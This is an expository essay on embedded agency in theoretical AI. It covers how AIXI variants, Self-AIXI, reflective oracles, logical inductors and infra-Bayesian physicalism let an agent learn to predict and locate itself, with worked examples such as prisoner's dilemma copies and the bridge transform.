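Neither theorem describes how joint AIXI would behave if it were run. The bad sequences are adversarial, and no program can generate one. If a computable rule chose the actions, the whole history would come from a computable source, and Solomonoff's limit would apply to it. If the environment took 20 bits to describe and the rule took 300, joint AIXI would lose at most about 320 bits on actions and percepts together, plus a constant. It would still learn the environment, but predicting its own actions would raise the limit by the length of its policy.

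However, Joint AIXI's policy isn't computable. Its hypotheses are processes whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. To choose an action, it must find the largest of several expected rewards, and a program whose estimates are still changing may never settle which one that is. So the agent's hypotheses may not include the environment together with the agent, even though they include the environment alone.

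The usual guarantees require a grain of truth, also called realisability. Joint AIXI may not meet this condition, because the agent's own actions are part of the data. Wyeth once thought that putting actions into the mixture was a brilliant solution, but now calls the result "a worse theory of intelligence". Because they have no useful guarantee about the actions, he and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

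That may be too pessimistic. In the copying world the percept is also the reward, so an agent that has learned the rule should send 1 every time. An endless sequence of 1s is about the easiest history to predict, and joint AIXI would predict it easily. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Matching what is known about AIXI would require a theorem on fast on-policy convergence for every environment in the agent's class, including those that involve chance. The theorem would have to limit the agent's errors on the histories its own choices produce. The positive result gives no rate, so the normalised mixture might need ten rounds or ten billion to become 95% sure of each percept in the copying world. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that the total error might be at most a constant times the complexity of the rule the percepts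 follow, but they expect a proof to need a different approach. It is also unknown whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues do this with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, and obtain a limit on total loss that covers the agent's own actions.

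## Which agents are guaranteed to learn to predict themselves, and at what rate?

Adding an agent to its own list of hypotheses is hard because the addition changes what the agent believes. This can change what the agent does, and its description on the list may then be wrong.

Game theorists encountered this problem first, in games where each player tries to predict the other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who learn by Bayes' law in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. They had to assume a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives some weight to the other's actual strategy.

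### Two players who cannot keep up with each other

Suppose Nora and Sam repeatedly show each other a coin. Nora wins a round if the coins match, and Sam wins if they differ. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other always shows heads and a 40% chance that the other always shows tails, and each cares only about the current round.

Both expect heads in the first round, so Nora shows heads and Sam shows tails. Nora is now certain that Sam always shows tails, so she switches to tails. Neither of Sam's two hypotheses has Nora showing heads and then tails, so he has no hypothesis left to update by Bayes' law.

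We can repair Sam's list by adding an exact description of Nora's strategy, which is to open with heads and then keep showing whatever Sam showed first. If he gives this new hypothesis a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each, he still opens with tails. When he sees Nora's heads, his probability for the new hypothesis rises to 57%, so he expects tails next and shows heads. But Nora was sure that Sam always shows tails, so now she has no hypotheses left. If we repair her list too, her choices may change and Sam's list may be wrong again.

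Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. The solution must be a fixed point, meaning a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the players who reason with it. An embedded agent faces the same loop even when it is alone, because it must also predict itself.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can query the same oracle. Given a program, an input and a threshold p, it answers yes if the probability that the program will output 1 is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

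This freedom prevents contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always says yes, the program always outputs 0 and the answer is false, and if the oracle always says no, the program always outputs 1 and the answer is false again. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, where random answers are allowed. With a threshold of 70%, the oracle would have to say yes 30% of the time. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that there is an oracle whose answers about all programs are consistent at once.

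To choose between two actions, an agent can turn "which action has the higher expected reward?" into a question about whether some program outputs 1 more than half the time, ask the oracle, and follow its answer. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie. Such an agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, so a mixture of all such programs includes worlds that contain the agent. If Nora and Sam worked this way and knew each other's programs, the only consistent answers would make both of them show heads half the time.

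No ordinary computer could replace the oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for some reflective oracles, a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour, but it can't compute how close each guess is. If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle may divide the probability of that happening between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

### Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI

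Reflective AIXI is AIXI with a larger set of hypotheses, which covers every environment that a program with the oracle can generate, including environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. If the true environment is in this set, the agent's predictions of its percepts converge to the true ones and its total error is finite. However, reflective AIXI still plans its actions without predicting them, so it has no self-model.

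In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent with a self-model. It is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and it keeps a separate mixture of hypotheses about each. For every available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

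Self-AIXI optimises only its next action, but it can come to act as if it planned much further ahead. Once its self-model learns that it always improves the next action, its estimates account for the next improvement, which amounts to planning two steps ahead. The self-model can then learn to predict that behaviour too, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under two main assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour becomes as good as AIXI's in the limit.

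One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Catt et al. gave no example where this holds, but Meulemans et al. and Wyeth both point out that reflective oracles provide one.

The other assumption is that actions the agent doesn't take would not, on average, lead to situations where it expects to fall much further short of optimal behavior than it does on its usual path. If the agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger.

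Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a colleague, in which this fails. An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent isn't sure that it would swim once it was in the water. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim, it never jumps, so it never finds out that it would have swum. It can still predict its own behaviour perfectly, because it predicts that it will stay and it does.

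Meulemans and colleagues report that the assumption about untaken actions fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the need for this assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with small probability τ at each step. Every series of k actions then has probability at least (τ/number of actions)ᵏ. An agent whose overall predictions are accurate enough must therefore be right about what would follow any short series of actions, including jumping in and swimming.

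Their argument shows that the agent's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually stays within about 2τ/(1 − γ) of the best possible, where γ is the discount factor. If the agent explores once in a thousand steps and γ is 0.9, the shortfall is at most about 0.02. The proof doesn't give a rate, or any reason to expect the agent to reach this bound soon. With two actions to choose from, a particular series of three could have a probability as low as one in eight billion, and the argument applies only once the agent's overall error is small compared with that. The bound also compares the agent with the best it could do from its present situation, so an agent that died while exploring counts as optimal because it can no longer do any better.

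### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about itself only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. It can't use a fact about itself as evidence about where it is. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues can, because each of their hypotheses is a universe λ that gives probabilities to complete histories of actions and percepts. A universe has two parts:

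- λ(a | history), the probability that the agent takes action a next
- λ(e | history, a), the probability that it then receives percept e.

The agent's mixture is ρ = Σ w(λ) λ, where w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ. Every action and percept updates the same weights. The mixture has two parts, a self-model ρ(a | history) and an environment model ρ(e | history, a). Joint AIXI has the same structure, but its hypotheses may not include its own policy.

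To act, the agent uses what the paper calls the embedded best response, the policy with the highest expected reward when actions come from that policy and percepts come from ρ(e | history, a). These percept probabilities reflect what action a would reveal about which universe the agent is in, so the rule is a form of evidential decision theory. A causal version would update the weights only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version because it allows similar agents to cooperate and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities of this kind.

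The best response is well defined only if ρ gives every possible history a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise, the agent could not work out what would follow an action it is certain it won't take. Including in ρ one universe where everything happens at random is enough to satisfy the condition.

An agent that computes the full best response ignores its self-model when choosing actions. The paper also describes agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict their own actions after that. An agent that plans one step ahead works much like Self-AIXI, except that its beliefs about itself and the world can depend on each other.

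### The convergence theorem

Let υ (upsilon) be the true universe, which combines the agent's actual policy with its actual environment. The convergence theorem assumes that ρ dominates υ, as the universal mixture dominates its true source. In other words, ρ gives every finite history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that υ gives it. If the mixture includes υ, that fraction is at least υ's prior weight, which is how a grain of truth enters the proof. If the agent uses a best response or plans a fixed number of steps ahead, the theorem also requires a grain of uncertainty. It then guarantees, with probability one, that

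D(ρ, υ | history so far) → 0,

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and υ give to any future event. The event can be as distant as "the agent will one day leave the building". The same holds if the agent has just chosen an action and is waiting for the percept.

The theorem doesn't require a stable world or the chance to return to earlier situations, so the universe can contain other agents that are still learning. It follows from a result about merging opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The agent's predictions will eventually reach any accuracy we choose and stay there, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The guarantee is on-policy, so it doesn't cover predictions about actions the agent never takes.

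A second result limits the total error. Adding up the expected excess log loss on all actions and percepts gives

total excess log loss ≤ log₂[1/w(υ)] bits.

The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's limit, except that the data now include the agent's actions. Meulemans and colleagues say that limits of this kind imply very fast convergence. But this limit, like Solomonoff's, doesn't determine when the losses occur, so it doesn't give a time by which the agent will have learned to predict itself.

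### Playing against a copy

One of the paper's examples is simple enough that we can calculate how long learning takes. Two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The agents care only about the current round, and neither knows that the other is a copy.

Each agent gives a prior probability α to the hypothesis that both follow the same strategy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same range of possibilities. Let mₖ be the probability that a randomly drawn strategy defects in the first k rounds against an opponent that also defects. If the players are copies, one strategy produced both sets of defections, which has probability mₖ. If they are unrelated, two strategies did so independently, which has probability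 mₖ². After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy are therefore

α : (1 − α)mₖ.

Let c be the current probability that the other player is a copy and q the chance that an unrelated player cooperates next. An agent that cooperates expects 2c + 2(1 − c)q points, while one that defects expects 1 + 2(1 − c)q. Cooperating is better when c is above ½.

For illustration, suppose that a tenth of strategies defect forever against a defector, and that half of the remaining ones stop defecting at each round. Then mₖ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ᵏ. If α is 20%, the agent's beliefs develop as follows:

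| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 31% | Defect |
| 2 | 43% | Defect |
| 3 | 54% | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate in the fourth round. That raises the probability to 82%, because only about a quarter of the strategies that had defected three times would cooperate next. Both agents then cooperate in every later round. If α were 10%, they would defect for seven rounds before cooperating.

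If α is 5%, the agents defect forever. Each agent's probability that the other is a copy rises towards a limit of 34%, because a tenth of unrelated strategies would also defect forever. Each agent's predictions of both players still become almost perfect. So an agent's predictions can converge without the agent finding out how it is related to the other agents in its world.

A causal decision theorist would say cooperation is the wrong choice, because neither player affects the other's move, and defecting earns one more point whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent's choice is good evidence of what its copy will choose, and that two copies earn more when both reason this way. They disagree about whether an agent should count such evidence when deciding, which the convergence theorem doesn't settle.

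A Cartesian agent can also end up cooperating, but because it mistakenly believes that it controls the other player's move. Suppose it gives the same prior α to an environment that copies whatever move it makes. The odds for this hypothesis are again α : (1 − α)mₖ, so the agent's confidence rises through the same values as in the table and it starts cooperating in the same round. The game produces no evidence that could correct the mistake, because a copy of the agent would always make the same moves as an environment that copies the agent's moves.

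### The weight of a universe that contains the learner

The same game shows how the prior limits total error. Suppose the agent gives 1% to the strategy "defect three times, then always cooperate" among all the strategies it considers. With α at 20%, the true universe, in which both players follow this strategy, has a weight of

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.00208.

The agent's total log loss on both players' moves can therefore never exceed 8.9 bits. If its prior treated the players as unrelated, the weight would be only 0.01² and the limit would be 13.3 bits. The general formula for the difference is

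S = log₂ { w(universe) / [w(policy) × w(environment)] },

which the paper calls the degree of functional similarity between the agent and its environment. Here it is about 4.4 bits. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, like two programs built from the same AI model, or because they have found the same solution to a similar task.

S is the difference between two upper limits, so the actual saving can be smaller. In the first four rounds of the game, the agent loses 6.2 bits, while a predictor that treated the players as unrelated would lose 8.3. Meulemans and colleagues note that the two kinds of prior can make identical predictions even when S is large. They prove that linking the agent with its environment never increases the average loss under the agent's own prior. If the agent is less similar to its environment than the prior suggests, the upper limit on the loss is higher.

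To use the limit, however, we have to know the weight of the true universe. For a Cartesian agent, we could pick an environment and look up its weight. But an embedded agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior can change which universe is true. For example, if we raise α from 20% to 30%, the agents begin to cooperate after two rounds. In the true universe, both now play "defect twice, then always cooperate", and the prior might give that strategy much more or much less than 1%. We therefore have to work out how the agent behaves under the whole prior before we know which weight to look up.

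Calculating the weight takes a few lines of arithmetic in the prisoner's dilemma. For a universal mixture, nobody can calculate the exact weight, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for the universe, and no general method can find that length.

### A predictor that can query itself

Reflective oracles are one way to give embedded agents a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers the narrower question of whether, given the bits so far, the mixture's probability for a particular next bit is greater than p. The mixture covers programs that can query the inductor in the same way, so the inductor's predictions and the programs' behaviour depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some inductor satisfies all these requirements.

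The inductor keeps an agent's self-description short because a program for the whole universe can query the inductor for the agent's beliefs instead of encoding them. The program still needs to include the environment and the agent's rule for choosing actions. The lengths of the environment's program and the rule therefore bound the agent's total excess loss, up to a constant, even though the exact weight can't be determined.

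The inductor also avoids the reflective oracle's odd treatment of programs that never produce an output, because it leaves their missing probability unassigned. However, every agent that uses the inductor must have the same prior. A program must also decide how many queries it will make before each bit it prints, which rules out planning over an infinite future. The agents can instead plan further ahead as they gain experience. If the planning horizon grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero, the agent's behaviour approaches the best response to its beliefs. This result doesn't require Self-AIXI's assumption about untaken actions, but it again gives no rate of convergence.

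### Wyeth's one-step agent

Wyeth reached a similar design independently in 2025. His agent uses a reflective oracle to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. He combines this with action evidential decision theory, which applies the evidential rule only to the agent's next action. Like Self-AIXI, the agent predicts its later actions rather than planning them, so it doesn't have to assume that it will stay in control of itself. Because the oracle puts the agent among its own hypotheses, the usual on-policy convergence and the limit on total error apply.

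Wyeth argues that using one mixture instead of Self-AIXI's two makes surprisingly little difference. His joint mixture includes a hypothesis that combines Self-AIXI's two mixtures, and each of those mixtures includes the corresponding part of the joint one. The two approaches therefore assign any history probabilities that differ by at most a constant factor. As he puts it, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, while his agent can learn that it isn't. But a constant factor can still change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prior of 5% instead of 10% stopped the copies from ever cooperating.

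His agent can also cope with some kinds of damage, such as the radiation that makes the clean-up robot misbehave. If a program with the oracle could reproduce the radiation's effects, and every action always keeps some minimum chance of happening, the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the true ones. It can then learn that entering a radioactive room tends to make it misbehave, and stay out.

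The agent does worse if somebody swaps the wires for "left" and "right". It learns what happens after the robot turns left, but not that it has to send the command "right" to make the robot do so. To turn left, it keeps sending "left", and the robot keeps turning right. Hardened AIXI, which compares its recalculated choices with what happened, could learn to correct for the swap.

Wyeth also tried to prove that his agent would act almost optimally if it started out confident enough that it would keep following its own decision rule. He has since reported a gap in the proof.

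### Predicting oneself well and acting well

An agent can predict itself perfectly and still act badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, agents following any deterministic policies, however poor, can hold beliefs that make those policies look optimal to them and that experience never contradicts. For example, a robot may stay on its charger forever because it believes that leaving would destroy it. It correctly predicts that it will stay and that nothing will happen, so it has no prediction errors to learn from. A grain of truth doesn't help, because the robot is wrong about an action it never takes.

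An agent can also act well without a world model in which to find itself. Kim and Lee mainly study one such agent, AIQI, which predicts only how much reward it will receive after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and occasionally acts at random. They prove that, for any given limit, the designer can set AIQI's exploration rate and other parameters so that its shortfall from the best possible reward eventually stays below that limit.

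AIQI still needs a grain of truth about itself, because its future reward depends on its own future choices. Its hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its rewards under its own policy. If AIQI learns from a record of another agent's behaviour, it learns how much reward follows each action when the other agent makes all the later choices. It then picks its own actions as though that agent would go on making them. Kim and Lee prove that this can leave AIQI well short of the optimum forever, even where AIXI, learning from the same record, would come to act optimally.

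## What can an agent learn about itself when it is smaller than its world?

Most agents guaranteed to learn to predict themselves depend on reflective oracles or similar devices, which no ordinary computer could implement. A real agent has only the computing power its world supplies. It also can't follow everything the world does, because the world does more than run the agent.

This is why Soares's learner with limited computing power gives its own existence a prior of zero. Suppose it tests every program shorter than 20 bits and allows each one 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a million such programs, so the world that computes the learner must take at least a billion steps per turn, which is far over the limit for any program the learner tests.

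Raising the step limit doesn't help. If each program gets a billion steps, the learner needs about a million billion per turn, still a million times more than any program on its list can use.

A learner smaller than its world may still predict many things well. A short program can predict a traffic light without simulating the learner that is watching it. But suppose the learner's camera faces a screen that shows the last digit of the learner's own computation. If that computation takes a billion steps and the learner's hypotheses are programs limited to a thousand steps, then in general none of them can calculate the digit, so the learner has no hypothesis that explains the screen.

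Soares (2015) concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute. This involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts the agent already has. No satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed at the time.

### Having one's own code

The learner's trouble is not that a program can't contain a description of itself. It can, by storing a text once and using it twice, as in this instruction:

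Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own code. A program can use the same trick to read its own code instead of printing it.

Knowing the code is much easier than knowing what it will do. Suppose a program takes n steps to choose an action, and begins by simulating itself to see what it will choose. A full simulation takes at least n steps, and the program needs at least one more to use the result. So n would have to be at least n + 1, which is impossible. In practice, the simulated program would start a simulation of its own, and so on, and none of them would ever choose.

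An agent can store its complete source code and still be unable to simulate its next decision before making it. It then has to rely on shortcuts and estimates, which may be wrong.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016) provides a theory of such estimates. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output, and revises them every day. Each probability works like the market price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The program is a logical inductor if no quickly computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

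Since the inductor is a program, some of these statements are about its own probabilities. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the inductor learns to believe any true pattern in its own beliefs that can be written down efficiently, and to disbelieve any false one. For example, take a list of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out quickly, and let pₙ be the probability the inductor gives to φₙ on day n. Choose limits aₙ and bₙ and a margin δₙ that shrinks to zero, all of which must also be quick to compute. There is then an error εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

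if aₙ + δₙ < pₙ < bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives "aₙ < pₙ < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ.

If pₙ lies outside the limits by more than the margin, the inductor gives the same statement a probability below εₙ.

Some questions about oneself seem to have no stable answer. *Logical Induction* describes a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you are confident that the claim is true, it will be false, and if you are confident that it is false, it will be true. A logical inductor's probabilities are prices in a betting market, and for claims of this kind they converge to 80%. At a price of 79% the claim is true and buyers profit, while at 81% it is false and sellers profit. Bettors have no easy profit only when the price is so close to 80% that they can't tell which side it will fall on.

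These guarantees hold only in the limit. The definition rules out only unlimited winnings, which no strategy can make in a fixed number of days. So if somebody replaced the inductor's first billion days of probabilities with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. The theorem therefore gives no day by which the error must fall below 5%.

The inductor also doesn't have to identify itself. The statements refer to it by its source code, so it could be right about all of them without knowing that it is the program they describe, just as Lingens could read his own biography in the library without knowing that it was about him.

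### Searching the world for one's own code

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, propose an agent that looks for itself in the world. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside, as physics does. The agent knows its own source code by the same method a quine uses to print its own, and it checks where in each possible world that code is running and on what inputs. If the world runs the code on certain inputs, the agent should expect to observe them.

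This is meant to replace the bridge hypothesis, which Kosoy and Appel think distorts what a Cartesian agent believes. In their example, somebody throws a towel over an agent's camera. The agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of what it senses, and adding this exception makes its existing hypothesis only slightly longer. In the language of physics, the same event is an elaborate arrangement of particles around one particular camera, so a law that made an exception for it would be extremely complicated.

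A bridge can also lead an agent to locate itself in the wrong world. Suppose a powerful being in another universe simulates the agent's surroundings and makes the simulated agent very easy to point to. If this makes the whole hypothesis that the agent is in the simulation 20 bits shorter than the true one, the agent will consider it about a million times as likely. As long as the simulation matches the real world, no observation can correct this mistake. Kosoy and Appel worry that the being could then use it to influence the agent's actions in the real world.

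### Hypotheses with gaps

An agent that is smaller than its world can't have a complete description of that world on its list. Bayesian learning can go badly wrong in this situation, even on questions where the agent has the right answer available. Suppose an agent watches a stream of 0s and 1s. Even-numbered symbols are 1 with a probability of 60%, and odd-numbered ones with a probability of one third. The agent has two hypotheses:

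- The first is right about the even symbols but treats the odd ones as tosses of a fair coin.
- The second treats the even symbols as tosses of a fair coin but gives the odd ones a 30% chance of being 1, which is nearly right.

In each pair of symbols, the even one favours the first hypothesis by about 0.03 bits on average, and the odd one favours the second by about 0.08 bits. Within a few thousand pairs, the agent will almost certainly settle on the second hypothesis and so be wrong about the even symbols.

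Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind Kosoy and Appel's agent, lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world unspecified. It represents "Even symbols are 1 with a probability of 60%, and odd symbols could be anything" as the set of all probability distributions that fit this description. The agent calculates each plan's expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan, then picks the plan with the best worst case. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that this guarantees the agent at least that result in expectation, as long as the true distribution is in the set. Averaging the distributions would lose this guarantee, because it would turn the set back into a single Bayesian hypothesis.

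Kosoy's agent needs Knightian uncertainty to work out which programs the world is running. Economists use this term for uncertainty with no single probability attached to it.

### Which programs is the world running?

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical object is a lamp. Kosoy's test is whether the physical world would look different if the output were different.

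If the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1, the two outputs lead to different worlds, so the world is running the program. If the lamp is dark whatever the output, nothing physical depends on the program, and the world may not be running it. In an intermediate case, where the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 30% of the time when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 40%, so the world is running the program with a probability of at least 60%.

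The bridge transform is the formal version of this test. Let y be a complete list of what every program outputs, and let x be the state of the physical world. A hypothesis is a set Θ of distributions over pairs (y, x). The bridge transform adds a third item, α, which is the set of all lists that the physical facts leave open. It admits a distribution over triples (y, α, x) if it meets two conditions:

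1. The true list y always belongs to α.
2. If we replace each y with any other list, by whatever rule we like, and drop the cases where the new list is not in α, what remains is still in Θ.

Dropping cases can leave a total probability below one, so Θ also contains such incomplete distributions.

Under the second condition, we can change the outputs freely as long as they remain consistent with the state of the physical world. If the lamp copies the output, we can't change the output from 0 to 1 and leave the lamp dark, because Θ excludes that pair. So α can contain only lists with the actual output, which means that the output can be inferred from the physical world. If the lamp is always dark, Θ allows both outputs, and α can contain lists with either one.

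Kosoy argues that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses would make this test useless. Suppose the agent is certain that the output is 0 and that the lamp is always dark. Its only possible pair is "0 and dark", so changing the output to 1 gives a pair that Θ excludes. The world therefore passes the test for running the program, although the lamp has nothing to do with the program. An agent that knows the answer to 2 + 2 would likewise conclude that everything in the universe is computing 2 + 2. Giving each output a probability of 50% leads to the same result, and with Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program always counts as running.

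The same applies to the agent's own program. The agent can ask what would happen if it raised its left hand or its right only if it does not already have a fixed probability for which one it will raise.

### The red room

To find itself, the agent applies the test to its own code. Let G(h) be the action that the agent's code produces after the history h of actions and observations. In Kosoy's example, an agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares a world in which G responds to a red room by raising the left hand with one in which G responds by raising the right. If the two worlds differ physically under the hypothesis, something in the world is running G on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

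The search identifies the process that computes the agent, which is the part of self-location that Cartesian learners such as AIXI can't represent. It also removes the question of which duplicate the agent is, because the theory uses only whether a world runs G on a history, possibly with some probability, and not the number of copies. Kosoy told Filan that this number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is hard to say how many there are in one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or in one with thicker wires.

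Somebody might also run G on false memories. An agent that took such cases into account could never trust its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent treat its choice after a history as its own only if the world has also run G on every earlier part of that history, and G chooses the actions that the history records.

The test can show that a program is running but not that it isn't, because the agent can never rule out that some finer level of physics is running more programs. So the agent can become sure that the world contains it, but never that the world doesn't. Because the agent plans for the worst case, the original theory also requires it to prefer that more programs run. This means it could never regard a world as worse than nothing, and Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy has since proposed a version without this requirement.

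### Does the search take less time?

Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learning can take far longer than a count of bits suggests. This answers a possible defense of Solomonoff induction, which is that the bridge is easy to learn because a learner can pick up a thousand-bit bridge after at most about a thousand mistakes. If an agent gets a reward only for entering a password of 20 binary digits, it lacks just 20 bits of information but needs about half a million attempts on average, because each failure rules out only one of about a million possibilities. An agent could face the same difficulty in finding its body if only one exact series of commands made the body move.

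A physicalist agent might learn faster, because its hypotheses don't have to include a bridge. But Kosoy and Appel had not proved a better bound on its losses. Kosoy gave Filan an example of a simple result that should be provable. If an experiment causes no loss and reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent's loss should be the same as if it had known from the start. This result would not limit how long the experiment takes, and it would not cover experiments that cause losses, for which a bound would be most useful. About a year after the original post, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems, so there is still no identification time to compare with the Cartesian ones.

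### Choosing an agent from outside

Another way to deal with an agent's limits is to leave the self-model to the designer. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) define the best agent for a world that computes the agent and can change it. They first move the agent's memory and code into the environment but let an outside machine do its computing. They then remove that machine, so the environment does all the computing.

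Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ is the probability that the world will produce the contents πₜ next, u measures how good the history is, γₜ is the weight given to time t, and the sum runs over all possible contents. The designer picks the highest-value starting contents π₁ that fit within a set number of bits. The formula has no actions or observations because the agent's choices are part of what the world does.

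In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life that contains a pattern called its "heart". The agent scores 1 for every step the heart survives, but small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It may need to detect and avoid gliders, and its heart may drift far from where it began.

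Orseau and Ring score each agent by what happens to it, so they don't need a theory of self-reference. Such a theory seems necessary because an agent changes the world when it works out the effects of its actions. The highest-scoring agent has a self-model only if it helps the agent score well. An agent that dodges gliders by reflex could outscore one that uses its few cells to work out which square it occupies.

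Soares objects that the formula takes ρ, the beliefs about the world, as given. It therefore explains little about how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. A designer with a good ρ could in principle calculate how long the winning agent takes to identify itself, but the formula alone doesn't give that time.

### Learning that never finishes

The agent in Lewandowski and colleagues' grid world is a finite patch of cells, so its memory is also limited. If ten black-or-white cells hold its internal state, it has 1,024 possible states. With no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, so it can't produce any pattern with a longer cycle on its own. More cells would raise this limit, but the grid is unbounded and can always produce a pattern the agent can't match. The agent is also coarser than its world because it must be larger than a single cell, and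 slower because the grid may need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that such an agent should keep adapting instead of looking for a final answer. They measure its ability to do so by what they call interactivity,

I = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always outputs 0 and always receives 0 scores close to zero, because its future is simple. One that produces and receives only coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past says nothing about its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before.

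The highest interactivity an agent with capacity C can reach is between αC and C, give or take a constant, where α is a fraction below one. The lower bound is only a fraction of C because the agent has to divide its capacity between producing complicated behaviour and remembering enough of the past to predict that behaviour. A bigger agent can reach higher interactivity, but any finite agent is still limited by its capacity.

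Since no program can calculate K in general, the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and then chooses its next action. A simple predictor, which serves as the agent's self-model, is trained to predict these actions. At each step, the researchers simulate ten actions ahead and compare the errors of two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one still learning. They train the agent to make the difference as large as possible, so it has to act in ways that the frozen copy predicts poorly and the learning copy predicts better.

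The agent kept doing this when it chose its actions with a deep linear network, whose layers compute only weighted sums. Its actions followed a wave whose shape kept changing. Adding layers raised the score a lot, and widening them raised it slightly, though none of the networks had more than four layers. A standard nonlinear network failed, and its actions had no pattern that the predictor could learn. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that an unstable training method explains part of the difference.

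They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. With the measure used in the experiments, this is partly true by definition. If the predictor stops learning, its two copies become identical and the score is zero. If only the agent's way of choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can learn it, and the score falls. So the result doesn't show that every small agent must keep learning about itself. The heart in the Game of Life might survive for a very long time with a fixed routine. The experiment does show that an agent can keep making its self-model out of date even when nothing else is in its world.

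### Living with an outdated self-model

If an agent keeps changing, its identification time may be infinite even though it usually knows which part of the world it is. Suppose the agent always controls one of the eight dots on the screen, but control passes to another dot every hundred moves. The probability the agent assigns to its true dot drops sharply at every change, so it never stays above 95% for good. Yet the agent needs only about three moves to notice the change and find the new dot, so it steers the right one, and knows that it does, about 97% of the time. If control passed every ten moves, the figure would be about 74%.

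For an agent smaller than its world, the share of time its self-model is right is a more useful measure than the time at which learning ends. That share depends on how quickly the agent can correct the model compared with how quickly the model goes out of date. It also depends on computing power, because the agent can't use the same computing steps to work on its self-model and to choose what to do.

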